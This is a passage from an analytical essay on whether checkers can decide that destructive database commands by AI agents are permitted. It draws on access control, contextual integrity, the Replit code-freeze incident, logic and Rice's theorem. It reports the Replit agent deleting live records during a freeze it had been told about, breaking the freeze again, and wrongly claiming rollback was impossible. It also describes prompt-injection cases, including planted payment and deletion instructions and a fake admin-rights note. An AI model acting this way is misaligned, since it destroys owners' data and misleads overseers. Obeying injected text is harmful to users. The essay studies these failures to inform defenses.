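| Words and entitlement | A contractor writes "I approve deleting the customer archive". The archive belongs to the client. |
| Endorsement and entitlement | A user reads the exact command that would show her everyone's salary and gladly clicks "yes". |

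Better language understanding may close the gap between what users say and what they want. A preview helps users decide whether to approve a command's effect, since the engineer would see payroll on the list. Neither establishes whether a user is entitled to that effect. The user who wants the salaries knows what she wants, understands the command and approves it, so a checker that tested only whether the agent had understood her would let the command run. To block it, the checker needs a record from outside the conversation of who may see which data.

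Endorsement is hard to check because the person often has no existing view. The manager has never considered deleting last year's orders, so a checker must either predict her answer or ask her, which would prompt her to form a view.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a classic computer security story about entitlement, which Hardy called "nearly true." It is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write files there.

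The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers having the compiler refuse any file name in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. The compiler could instead refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever somebody added one. Both repairs are text filters, and they fail in the same way as a filter for the word DROP. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from both the user and its special permission and "had no way of expressing these intents", meaning it could not specify which authority it was using for which file.

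Tymshare first added a way for a program to declare which authority it was using. A request to use the billing file under the user's authority would then fail, because the user had no authority over that file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to favor capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and he can't pass one he doesn't hold.

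Passing a capability settles whether the user is entitled to change a file, but a user who passes the capability for his own thesis by mistake will still lose the thesis. "Intent" in Hardy's story means only which authority a program is exercising, which is narrow enough for a machine to check.

An agent is also a deputy, because it acts on the user's requests with whatever credentials its operators supply or it finds, like the token at PocketOS.

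### Norms that belong to a setting

Whereas Hardy attached permissions to files, Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, attached them to social settings. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that the leading theories of privacy did not deal satisfactorily with surveillance in public. It proposed instead that gathering and sharing information must be appropriate to the context and follow that context's norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates appropriateness with a medical visit, where it is normal to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary. A doctor who then tells the patient's employer about that condition breaks the norms of distribution, even though it was appropriate for the patient to tell the doctor.

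Nissenbaum (2007) lists the theory's key elements as contexts, informational norms, appropriateness, roles, and principles of transmission. Principles of transmission are the conditions on a flow of information, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

Deleting data sends information to nobody, so the theory doesn't directly cover `DELETE`, but its structure still applies. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, apply it to the actions of agents that operate a person's computer. They observe that deleting a file is safe when the user has explicitly named it, but risky without authorization or when the file is critical. The requester and the target replace the sender and recipient, and a condition such as "only after checking the backup" replaces a transmission principle.

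The norms themselves don't carry over so easily. Doctors have had centuries to work out confidentiality, and people still dispute its limits. There is no comparable custom about whether an agent may use a key it finds in a file while doing an unrelated job. Contextual integrity shows what kind of rule to look for, but someone still has to decide what the rule is.

### Four properties and five oracles

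Siu and colleagues give the most explicit definition for agents. They write their six-part context at step $t$ as

$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

The first four terms are the prompt, history, memory and environment, and the last two are the authenticated sources and the access map. The four tests are task alignment, action alignment, source authorization and data isolation.

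The running example is a cooking assistant. It fails task alignment if it goes from ordering ingredients to buying the skillet that a recipe recommends. It fails action alignment if it looks through the user's medical records when asked only for recipe ideas. It fails source authorization if it follows an instruction on a recipe website to pay with a particular card. It fails data isolation if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another user.

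To state these tests exactly, they need five functions they call oracles. An oracle here is defined by the answer it returns, whether or not anyone can compute that answer. Cryptographers similarly define an ideal version of a protocol and then ask how close a real one comes.

| Oracle | What it returns | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| $H_p$ | The objective behind the user's prompt | Approximations, such as measures of how similar two texts are |
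| $H_{Tr}$ | Whether the steps so far serve that objective | Language models as judges; formal checks in some systems |
| $H_a$ | Whether the next action serves it | The same |
| $I$ | Which inputs acted as instructions for this action | Coarse methods only; an open research problem |
| $L$ | Which source each input came from | Partial; nobody can reliably trace sources through a neural network |

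Their example is an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. If the user asked for a clean-up and typed the instruction herself, $L$ traces it to an authenticated source, $H_p$ returns "clean up the folder", and $H_a$ returns 1 because the deletion serves that objective. If she asked for a summary of her inbox and the same instruction arrived inside an email, $L$ traces it to a stranger and $H_a$ returns 0.

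Ordinary systems already contain much of the context. Login systems supply $S_{auth,t}$, access-control lists supply most of $G$, and an agent's software can log its actions and memory. The missing part is mostly judgment. Siu and colleagues also require the objective to fall within an allowed set, but they say developers typically establish the boundary of that set in training, so there may be no written list to check against.

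Results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, suggest which approximations matter. Restricting the agent to tools that fit the task cut successful attacks by 88%, while methods that only mark or repeat parts of the input cut them by at most 28%. A detector of planted instructions cut them by 86%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. These figures measure resistance to attackers, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods handle an authorized user's mistakes.

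The definition is also flawed because its source test can never reject an action that the action test accepts. The source test passes an action if every source behind it is authenticated or if $H_a = 1$, and the action test already requires $H_a = 1$. This conflicts with the paper's own payment example, in which the choice of card counts as a violation even though both alignment tests pass. Data isolation probably wouldn't catch the violation either, because the ingredient list may have to go from the same website to the same shop. To fix the definition, someone would have to list which choices outside text may determine, such as how much tofu to buy, and which only the user may make, such as which card to charge.

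The confused deputy causes similar trouble. In the paper's version, a logged-in user without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salaries. The paper classifies this as a failure of source authorization, but the user is authenticated, so the test as written passes. Data isolation should catch the violation when the agent sends her the figures. If she instead asks the agent to delete the salary table, no figures are returned, and the outcome depends on whether $L$ attributes the command to her or to the agent that wrote it. The simplest fix is to also require that the requester have permission for the target, which is close to Tymshare's first repair.

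### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when a team has decided to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wiped live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, an instruction in the project file `replit.md` also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

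heise online gives the command, as the agent reported it, as `npm run db:push`. `npm run` starts a script saved in the project under a name, and by convention a script named `db:push` updates the database's structure to match the code. Developers run such scripts many times a day while building an app.

Lemkin's declaration of a freeze changed no table, so the command would have done the same thing before it as after. The freeze made even routine updates impermissible, because Lemkin owned the project and was clearly entitled to forbid them. The directive was stored in a file, so it was technically part of the system's state, but the database's operation did not depend on that file.

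The evidence is incomplete. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built pet project. The claim that the agent "panicked" at an apparently empty database comes from the agent's own later messages, which are as weak a source here as they were in the PocketOS case. Lemkin's company and the press also place the eleven all-caps warnings in different contexts. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* connects them with unauthorized code changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin on them right after describing a different fault, a database full of fictional people.

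The agent destroyed live records, and it also made a change when its owner had forbidden changes. Deleting the records would have been a disaster even without a freeze. Running a harmless `db:push` would still have violated the freeze. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. The Register reports that Lemkin wrote on July 20 that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He also wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. The report mentions no lost data from that second breach.

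Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", Fortune reports, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Until then, Replit had used one database for both. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent can't modify the production database. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

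This protects the data whether or not a freeze is in effect. Masad also promised a planning mode in which the agent only talks, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. A more direct solution would be a switch that only the owner can operate and that suspends the agent's write permission. Turning the switch off would give the explicit permission Lemkin had asked for, and the freeze would not depend on how the agent interpreted his instructions in capital letters.

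### When two situations look the same

A database that checks only the login and the command can't distinguish the minute before a freeze from the minute after. Let a checker's view, $V(c, s, r)$, be everything it receives about a situation, including any logs it queries and any conversation it reads. The argument has three premises:

1. The checker's answer depends only on its view, and perhaps on a random draw.
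2. Two situations, A and B, produce the same view.
3. The command is permissible in A and impermissible in B.

Let $q$ be the probability that the checker blocks when it has that view. Blocking is the mistake in A, so the probability of a false positive there is $q$. Letting the command through is the mistake in B, so the probability of a false negative is $1 - q$. The two error probabilities therefore satisfy

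$$q + (1 - q) = 1$$

A deterministic checker has $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, so it is certain to be wrong in one of the two cases. One that flips a fair coin is wrong half the time in each. As with the label $L(c)$, a more capable checker can't avoid this limit, and neither can a human expert who sees the same information.

Real views usually overlap without being identical. Suppose that in 30% of situations like B the log contains a warning that never appears in situations like A. A checker that blocks only on the warning makes no false positives and misses 70% of the forbidden commands, so its errors add up to 0.7, and no other rule based on that view gets a lower sum. In general, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the false positive and false negative probabilities,

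$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when the views match exactly and 1 when they never overlap.

A badly informed checker can still be useful. Suppose a wrongly blocked command wastes five minutes, a wrongly permitted one wastes forty hours, and one in a thousand commands that look the same to the checker is impermissible. Allowing them all loses an average of 2.4 minutes per command, while blocking them all loses about five. Blocking is better once more than about one in 480 is impermissible. Choosing between the two policies therefore requires estimates of how common impermissible commands are and how much time each kind of mistake wastes, which the argument doesn't provide.

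Premise 2 is the one to question in practice, because whether it is true depends on the checker. Siu and colleagues go too far in claiming that a defense must verify all four of their properties to separate the legitimate and malicious versions of their example. By their own description, the two file deletions differ in both the authenticated sources and the objective, so a checker that used only the instruction's source could distinguish them, although it would fail on other pairs.

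In the Replit incident, premise 2 holds for the database but not for the agent. Missing information can't explain the agent's error, because it had been told about the freeze, many times by Lemkin's account, and could tell a frozen project from an unfrozen one.

### Asking, and reading more

A checker can tell A from B by asking, as long as the answer would differ between them, because the answer becomes part of its view. The engineer who forgot about payroll will say no once she sees it on the list.

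Asking for confirmation sometimes fails to distinguish an acceptable deletion from an unacceptable one. A thief with a stolen login will confirm the deletion, and so will an honest developer who wrongly believes that the table is a copy. The person running the command also may not be the one whose permission counts. If a developer writes "Maria approved this" and Maria approved it only over the phone, the checker has to contact Maria.

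Frequent questions also become less useful. Gong and colleagues warn that repeated confirmation prompts tire users, who then approve actions without considering them carefully. Suppose a user approves 98% of the commands she should approve and 90% of those she should refuse. Then $\delta$ in the bound above is 0.08, and the error rates of a checker that relies on her answer add up to 0.92, which is barely better than having no answer.

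The other response is to have the checker read more, which often works. It may find the freeze in the calendar, or learn from the work ticket who asked for the deletion. But each new source lets more people influence the decision. Siu and colleagues give the example of a malicious document stating that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. If the agent stores that line in its memory, it may later grant her access that nobody with the authority to do so ever approved. Extra context therefore helps only if the checker can also tell whose claims it is relying on, which again requires $L$.

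### The data is gone either way

Deleting a database does the same harm to the people who needed the data whether a thief, a confused colleague or the owner did it. The deletion is a violation only if it was done without permission from anyone entitled to give it. If Holt has her own photos deleted and regrets it the next day, she has suffered a harm, but nobody has committed a violation. The second breach of Lemkin's freeze was a violation with no reported harm.

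The requester's intent does not reduce the harm once a command has run. Crane's bookings were just as hard to find even though the agent had been trying to fix a credential. But the harm does depend on what the people affected wanted. Losing her row hurts Holt if she wanted to keep her account, but she would welcome it if she had asked the shop to delete her data.

Before the command runs, the requester's intent also helps predict harm. Someone who deletes logs to hide a theft will probably delete the backups next, whereas someone clearing disk space will stop when there is enough.

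An action is a violation if the person wasn't entitled to take it, even if they meant well. Intent matters when permission was given only for a particular purpose. If the shop lets support workers delete customer rows only to honor erasure requests, a worker who deletes Holt's row out of spite commits a violation, even though he uses the same login and command as he would for a real request. If the shop let workers delete rows for any reason, his act would be petty but not a violation.

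Backups and delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, limit harm without any knowledge of intent. They can't help once an unauthorized user has read the salaries, and they don't address harmless violations, which matter more than they seem to. Teams declare freezes because nobody can predict which change will break something, and a colleague may be copying the data or rehearsing a demonstration on the assumption that it won't change. If an agent edits code during a freeze and only by luck breaks nothing, the team still has no reason to rely on the next freeze.

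## Whether the conditions for a safe command can be fully written down

Even a checker that can read the whole database, knows who is asking and can trust what it reads needs a rule. Suppose a shop's database has 900 tables, many of them apparently abandoned, and the owner wants a rule for dropping tables that is exact enough for a program to apply. Its conditions must permit every acceptable drop and forbid every other one. The shop is invented, but the exceptions that complicate such a rule are ordinary.

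### One rule for dropping a table

If the rule is that a table can be dropped when nobody has read it for 30 days, it permits dropping `stock_count` in November, although the accountant needs that table every January 2 for the annual stock valuation. Extending the window to 400 days protects `stock_count` but not `batches`, which records which customer received which batch of each product. The shop will read `batches` only if a manufacturer recalls something, which hasn't happened in nine years. The rule can also be too strict. The nightly backup program reads every table to copy it, so the rule permits no drops at all unless the owner specifies which reads count.

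A second condition, that a backup contains the table and someone has test-restored it, would let the shop undo some of the mistakes the first condition allows, but not all of them. The shop keeps backups for 90 days, so if it drops `batches` in March and a recall comes in September, the last backup that contained the table will have expired in June. The `backup_keys` table can also meet the condition, because last week's test restore ran while the table still existed. But it holds the keys that decrypt the backups, so dropping it makes every backup unreadable.

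The third condition is the consent of the table's owner. The company's register lists the owner of `batches` as a buyer who left in 2023. Her successor has never heard of the table but consents. Consent also can't override the law. Tax rules may require the shop to keep invoices for years, and a court may order it to preserve records during a lawsuit. So the rule needs a fourth condition, that no law or court order requires the shop to keep the table.

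A duty to erase turns the earlier conditions upside down. The shop once collected medical certificates from job applicants and no longer has any lawful reason to hold them. Staff still open the table every week, so the first condition blocks the drop. The manager would rather keep it, so the third blocks it too. The second does worse, because a surviving backup is one more copy that the law wants gone. Let $u$ mean that nobody has read the table for 400 days, $b$ that a tested backup exists, $o$ that the owner consents, $k$ that a legal duty requires keeping the table and $e$ that one requires erasing it. The rule is now

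$$\text{may drop} \iff \neg k \land \big(e \lor (u \land b \land o)\big)$$

Then one applicant out of 3,000 asks the shop to erase her file. If $e$ covers any duty to erase something in the table, the rule also permits deleting the other 2,999 files. The owner narrows $e$ to a duty to erase the whole table. At three the next morning, a debugging table grows out of control and fills the production disk, and new orders start to fail. A monitoring program reads that table every minute, and its owner is asleep. Any engineer would drop the table, but the rule forbids it.

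Nobody has proved that this list is endless. For one small shop it might end at fifteen conditions, but the owner could not know that the fifteenth was the last. Most of the exceptions came from outside the database, from an accountant's calendar, a possible recall, a resignation and a statute, and somebody had to know about each one before anyone could write it down.

### The qualification problem and the frame problem

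John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, found it hard to list every condition an action depends on when he tried to express common sense in logic. He called this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks, all unbroken, and the oars have to fit the rowlocks. A rule that lists these conditions is already clumsy, and any reader can think of another condition to add.

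Adding more sentences doesn't cure the problem, McCarthy argued in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1980), because ordinary logic is monotonic: whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when the set grows. Writing $A \vdash q$ for "$q$ follows from $A$",

$$\text{if } A \vdash q \text{ and } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } B \vdash q$$

Let $A$ be the facts that nobody has read the `batches` table for 400 days, that a tested backup exists and that the owner consents, and let $q$ be "the shop may drop the table". If $A$ proves $q$, then $A$ together with "a court has ordered the shop to keep the table" also proves $q$. Whoever writes the rule can avoid this only by withholding $q$ until the facts rule out every possible obstacle. People instead conclude $q$ from $A$ and take it back when they learn of the court order.

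McCarthy's formal version of this habit is called circumscription. The author puts all the exceptions into a single predicate, $\mathit{obstacle}(t)$, and writes

$$u(t) \land b(t) \land o(t) \land \neg\,\mathit{obstacle}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{mayDrop}(t)$$

Circumscription then assumes that a table has an obstacle only if the known facts imply one. If the only recorded obstacle is the audit of `invoices_2019`, every other table counts as clear until somebody records an obstacle for it. McCarthy called such conclusions conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones. A program can act on the conjecture at once, or first look for facts that would change it.

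He illustrates this with the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Solvers assume that the boat doesn't leak and that there's no bridge nearby, although the puzzle mentions neither. The assumption is safe because people who set puzzles are supposed to mention whatever matters. Nobody guarantees that the records for a production database do the same. Circumscription gives a checker a principled way to reason from those records, but its conclusions are only as reliable as the records, which in this case are incomplete because nobody at the shop wrote down what `batches` is for.

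The frame problem concerns a command's effects. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will achieve its goal. The proof requires statements of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. McCarthy's later draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the problem as avoiding having to state everything that doesn't change. For example, without a statement that moving a block doesn't change its color, the program can't prove that a red block is still red after the move. With 50 commands and 2,000 facts, the program may need close to 100,000 such statements.

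The frame problem arises for a checker that reasons about a command before it runs. PostgreSQL itself can drop `orders` and leave `customers` alone without a statement that `customers` stays the same. The usual shortcut for a checker is to assume that anything the command's description doesn't mention stays the same. That assumption would have failed at PocketOS where, by Crane's account, deleting the volume also deleted its backups. A checker whose description of `volumeDelete` mentioned only the volume would have concluded that the backups would survive.

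### What a specification assumes about the world

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on requirements for software, separated what a customer wants from what a program can do. A requirement is a condition on the world outside the machine. A specification describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world, and may mention only things that the machine can detect or control. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, join the two with a set of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. With $K$ for those facts, as in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), the relation is

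$$K,\ \mathit{Spec} \vdash R$$

The requirement $R$ follows from the specification together with $K$, and in general not from the specification alone.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo. Software controls the lock, and the zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The computer gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway point, but not when the visitor enters, so the requirement can't serve as the specification. Jackson and Zave replace it with "pushes never exceed payments" and derive that the machine must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds after visitors use up the coins. The derivation relies on the facts that pushes and entries alternate, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart.

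If the damper wears out, visitors can push 400 milliseconds apart. One visitor pays and pushes, a second follows 400 milliseconds later, and the software locks the barrier at 700 milliseconds, within its deadline. The zoo has admitted two people for one coin. The software has met its specification, so testing against it would find no fault, but the requirement has failed. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits before locking, since another coin may arrive and make the lock unnecessary. That is sensible with a good damper, but a machine that locked within 50 milliseconds would have kept the second visitor out even with a worn one.

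Two of their conditions on specifications explain much of the trouble with the table. First, a specification may mention only what the machine shares with the world. A database can't detect whether somebody needs a table, so the specification's author substitutes "somebody has read this table" and has to assume that everyone who needs a table reads it in a way that the log records. Second, a specification may refer only to the past and the present, because the machine can't evaluate the future. Whether somebody will need a table depends on the future, so the author also has to assume that past reading predicts future need, which is false for `batches`.

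The assumption about the log can be false even when the other conditions hold. Suppose the shop's analysts read from a replica, and the main server doesn't record those reads. They open `returns_2022` forty times a day, but the main server's log shows no reader in 400 days. A tested backup exists, the warehouse manager consents and no law applies, so the checker permits the drop. The replica copies the deletion within seconds, and the analysts' reports stop working.

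The owner could add a clause about replicas, or change the shop to make the assumption true, for example by requiring analysts to register the tables they depend on. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No software can do this with ordinary lift equipment, which can't detect which passenger pressed the button, so the customer would have to change the lift.

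Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* treats it as complete when someone has found a $K$ and a specification that together satisfy $R$. A specification can therefore be proved complete relative to a particular $K$ and $R$, but the proof won't show that $K$ contains a false sentence or that $R$ leaves out the tax authority. Jackson is pessimistic about getting $K$ right in general. He observes that an unbounded collection of considerations may bear on any statement about the environment, so a general statement may have unlimited exceptions. McCarthy's rowboat example is similar.

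### Don't disturb, and restore

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to build some of these conditions into software agents. Their example is an agent told to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable document files that nobody had copied to tape. They propose two kinds of constraint that apply to every task.

The first is `dont-disturb`. To protect files without a copy, a user writes

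`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

which covers every $f$ and means that no action may make the statement in brackets false. Deleting a file makes the second half false, which is harmless if the first half is true. In general, let $W_0$ be the world at the start, $W_j$ the world after the agent's $j$-th action, and $C\theta$ the constraint applied to particular objects, such as one file. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step $j$ and every choice of objects,

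$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where $\models$ means that the statement holds in that world. The agent has to avoid new violations but needn't repair old ones. If a file that should be private was already readable when the agent started, it can stay readable.

Under this definition, any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing changes nothing and so satisfies them all. This is true even in a case like DigiCert's, where leaving things alone broke the rules. Checking ordinary constraints for consistency, however, is undecidable.

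When a planned action threatens a constraint, the planner has four options. It can ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can make sure the condition is false. It can add a step that removes the harm, or it can refuse the action. For the deletion of `paper.tex`, which exists and has no copy on tape, the first two options don't apply, so the planner must archive the file first or find another way to free space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order, because `dont-disturb` takes priority over the user's request.

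The second constraint, `restore`, is weaker because it applies only at the end of the plan and the user's goal overrides it. Under `restore(compressed(f))`, for example, an agent that unpacks old mail files to search them should pack them again when it finishes.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged their method's drawbacks. Checking an action is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of its effects times the size of the constraints. But refusing actions can force the planner to search much deeper, and it may never halt. The cleaning-up procedure can fail if the planner chose a messy action early when a tidy one was available. The constraints also can't express a trade-off, such as losing one unimportant file to save a server. Preferences over outcomes could, but then the planner might have to examine every plan to find the best. Weld and Etzioni considered having agents stop people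 from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action description lists everything the action affects. They end the paper by asking how to relax the first two assumptions.

The analogous constraint for tables is "don't make a table disappear unless it has a backup". It would have saved `batches` for 90 days. For the medical certificates it does harm, because a planner working correctly would naturally satisfy it by archiving the table before dropping it, which creates a new copy of the data that the law requires the shop to destroy. Weld and Etzioni showed how to enforce a constraint once someone has written it, but somebody still has to write one with the right exceptions.

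### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have lived with gaps like these for a long time. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do, and what it earns, in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that even a simple order, 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, isn't complete. The parties don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons why contracts have gaps with the reasons why designers misstate an AI system's reward, the score that training teaches it to maximize. Most of these reasons apply to the shop's rule too:

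| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in AI, per Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | In the shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Side effects that the designer missed | Product recalls |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Costly engineering | A lawyer would have to review 900 tables |
| Courts can't observe or verify a fact | Learning problems that nobody has solved | An analyst's private plan to use a table next week |
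| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward | The owner amends the rule after each mistake |
| The parties leave disputes to a third party | The same | An administrator decides unclear cases |

Only the first row describes an oversight. In the other rows, the author may know about the gap and have good reasons to leave it open. For example, a company that required legal review for every forgotten table would spend more on the reviews than it saved in disk space.

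Contracts work even when they leave things out, because other people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a standard example in which a robot is trained to carry boxes across an empty room and a vase later appears in its path. If the robot's reward counts only boxes, it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes walks around it. Courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she expects that if she broke the vase she would have to pay for it, lose work or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI alignment also needs such outside sources of norms.

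They think loading a list of norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they illustrate this with two versions of the vase example. In one, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In the other, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A machine constrained to minimize its impact would act wrongly in the first case, and one constrained to deliver quickly would act wrongly in the second.

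The analogy is useful, but it fits agents less well than it did in 2018. Developers train language models on a great deal of text about what people expect of each other, so a current model can usually explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase. But an agent that knows what people expect may still not do it. In the Replit case, the freeze was an express term, repeated in capitals, and the agent changed the database anyway. A mover also has something to lose, whereas nobody can fine an agent, and the shop bears the loss when the agent drops the wrong table.

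Economists also conclude from incomplete contracts that somebody must have the authority to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. In the standard models, that authority should go to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the joint result. For a software checker, the default setting decides the cases its rule doesn't cover. If the rule doesn't cover a command on a debugging table at three in the morning, the checker will block the command, allow it or call someone, depending on the default. Whoever set the default has therefore decided the case in advance, so it deserves at least as much thought as any clause in the rule.

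### Gödel's incompleteness is something else

People sometimes connect gaps in a rule with Gödel's theorem because both are called "incompleteness". Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that a program could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, can neither prove nor refute some statement about numbers.

The shop's rule isn't that kind of system. It depends on five yes-or-no facts, $u$, $b$, $o$, $k$ and $e$, and returns a definite answer for each of their $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so it leaves nothing open in the logician's sense. It's still incomplete, because none of the five facts covers the possibility of a recall.

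Even a machine that could answer every mathematical question correctly, including those that Gödel's theorem puts beyond any particular set of axioms and those no program can decide, couldn't determine whether the shop must keep `invoices_2019`. That depends on the tax code, the audit and what the accountant promised the inspector. The specification would still lack this information, though a phone call to the accountant might supply it.

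Adding Gödel's unprovable statement as a new axiom is guaranteed, by a theorem, to produce a system with another unprovable statement. Each new clause about tables similarly seemed to lead to another exception, but only experience suggests that this would continue, and someone who wrote a rule for a single disposable test server might finish.

### Rules that only need to be strict enough

A practical engineer may object that a rule doesn't have to be complete. It only has to avoid permitting disasters, and it can refuse any case it doesn't cover. Let $A$ be the set of situations in which a drop is acceptable and $P$ the set in which the rule permits it. The shop's owner was aiming for $P = A$. A conservative rule needs only $P \subseteq A$, so its author can permit drops in a part of $A$ that is easy to describe and refuse the rest.

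The shop might permit drops only in a schema called `scratch`, and only of tables that the same user created within the past day. Suppose people and agents request 400 drops in a year, and 360 meet this condition. Of the other 40, three would be disasters. The rule blocks all three without mentioning recalls, audits or decryption keys, but it also blocks 37 safe drops. If an administrator spends twenty minutes on each of the 40 refusals, that takes about 13 hours a year, which is worthwhile to protect a database that the business depends on. However, the rule is useless for an agent assigned to clear out old tables, because it would refuse every request.

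The conservative rule also depends on an assumption. $P \subseteq A$ is true only if `scratch` never contains anything valuable, and sooner or later a colleague will load the only copy of a customer survey there because it is convenient. But the shop can make this assumption true. If a program wipes `scratch` every night and everyone knows it, people will soon stop keeping valuable data there. No comparable measure could ensure that nobody will ever need a table that has gone unread for 400 days.

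The owner can also start with a less destructive command. Renaming a table breaks every program that reads it under the old name, and renaming it back repairs them. If the shop renames `stock_count` in November and waits 400 days to drop it, the accountant's program fails on January 2, somebody complains, and the owner restores the old name. This finds readers that no log recorded. It won't protect `batches` unless a recall occurs within the 400 days.

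The objection also depends on refusal being harmless. That is true for most of the 37, but one of them is the table of medical certificates. European data protection law normally gives a company a month to act on a valid request for erasure, and a checker that keeps refusing will make the shop miss that deadline. If a rejected applicant has meanwhile sued, a court may order the same certificates preserved as evidence. Either permitting or refusing the drop could then break a legal duty, so the rule can't stay safe by leaving the case out of $P$. Someone has to read the court's order and the applicants' requests and decide which files must be deleted.

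## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

Suppose the shop's owner gives up on a rule for all 900 tables and asks only that no program ever delete `orders`. Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, even with a complete copy of the database and unlimited time.

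### The theorem and its proof

Number every program in some general-purpose language 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write $\varphi_i$ for the function that program $i$ computes. The function gives the program's output for each input and is undefined wherever the program never finishes. Let $Q$ be a property of such functions, such as "returns 0 for every input". $Q$ is non-trivial if some program's function has it and some other program's function lacks it. By Rice's theorem, for every non-trivial $Q$ the set

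$$\{\, i : \varphi_i \text{ has } Q \,\}$$

is undecidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for classes of sets: "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" corresponds to decidable.

$Q$ has to be a property of the function alone, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Contains the word DROP" is a property of the program's text, not of its function, and a text search can decide it.

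Deleting a table is an action rather than an output, and a program could delete `orders` and then run forever without any output. The theorem still holds if $Q$ describes a program's sequence of visible actions instead of its output. Pérez-Acle sets up the problem this way in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). The proof below covers this version of the theorem.

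Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had such a procedure, $H(p, x)$, which always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program $p$, computes $H(p, p)$, and loops forever if the answer is "stops" but stops if the answer is "runs forever". When $G$ runs on its own text, whichever answer $H$ gives about that run is wrong, so $H$ can't exist.

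Next, take any program $p$ and any input $x$, and write this script:

```
simulate p on x
DROP TABLE orders
```

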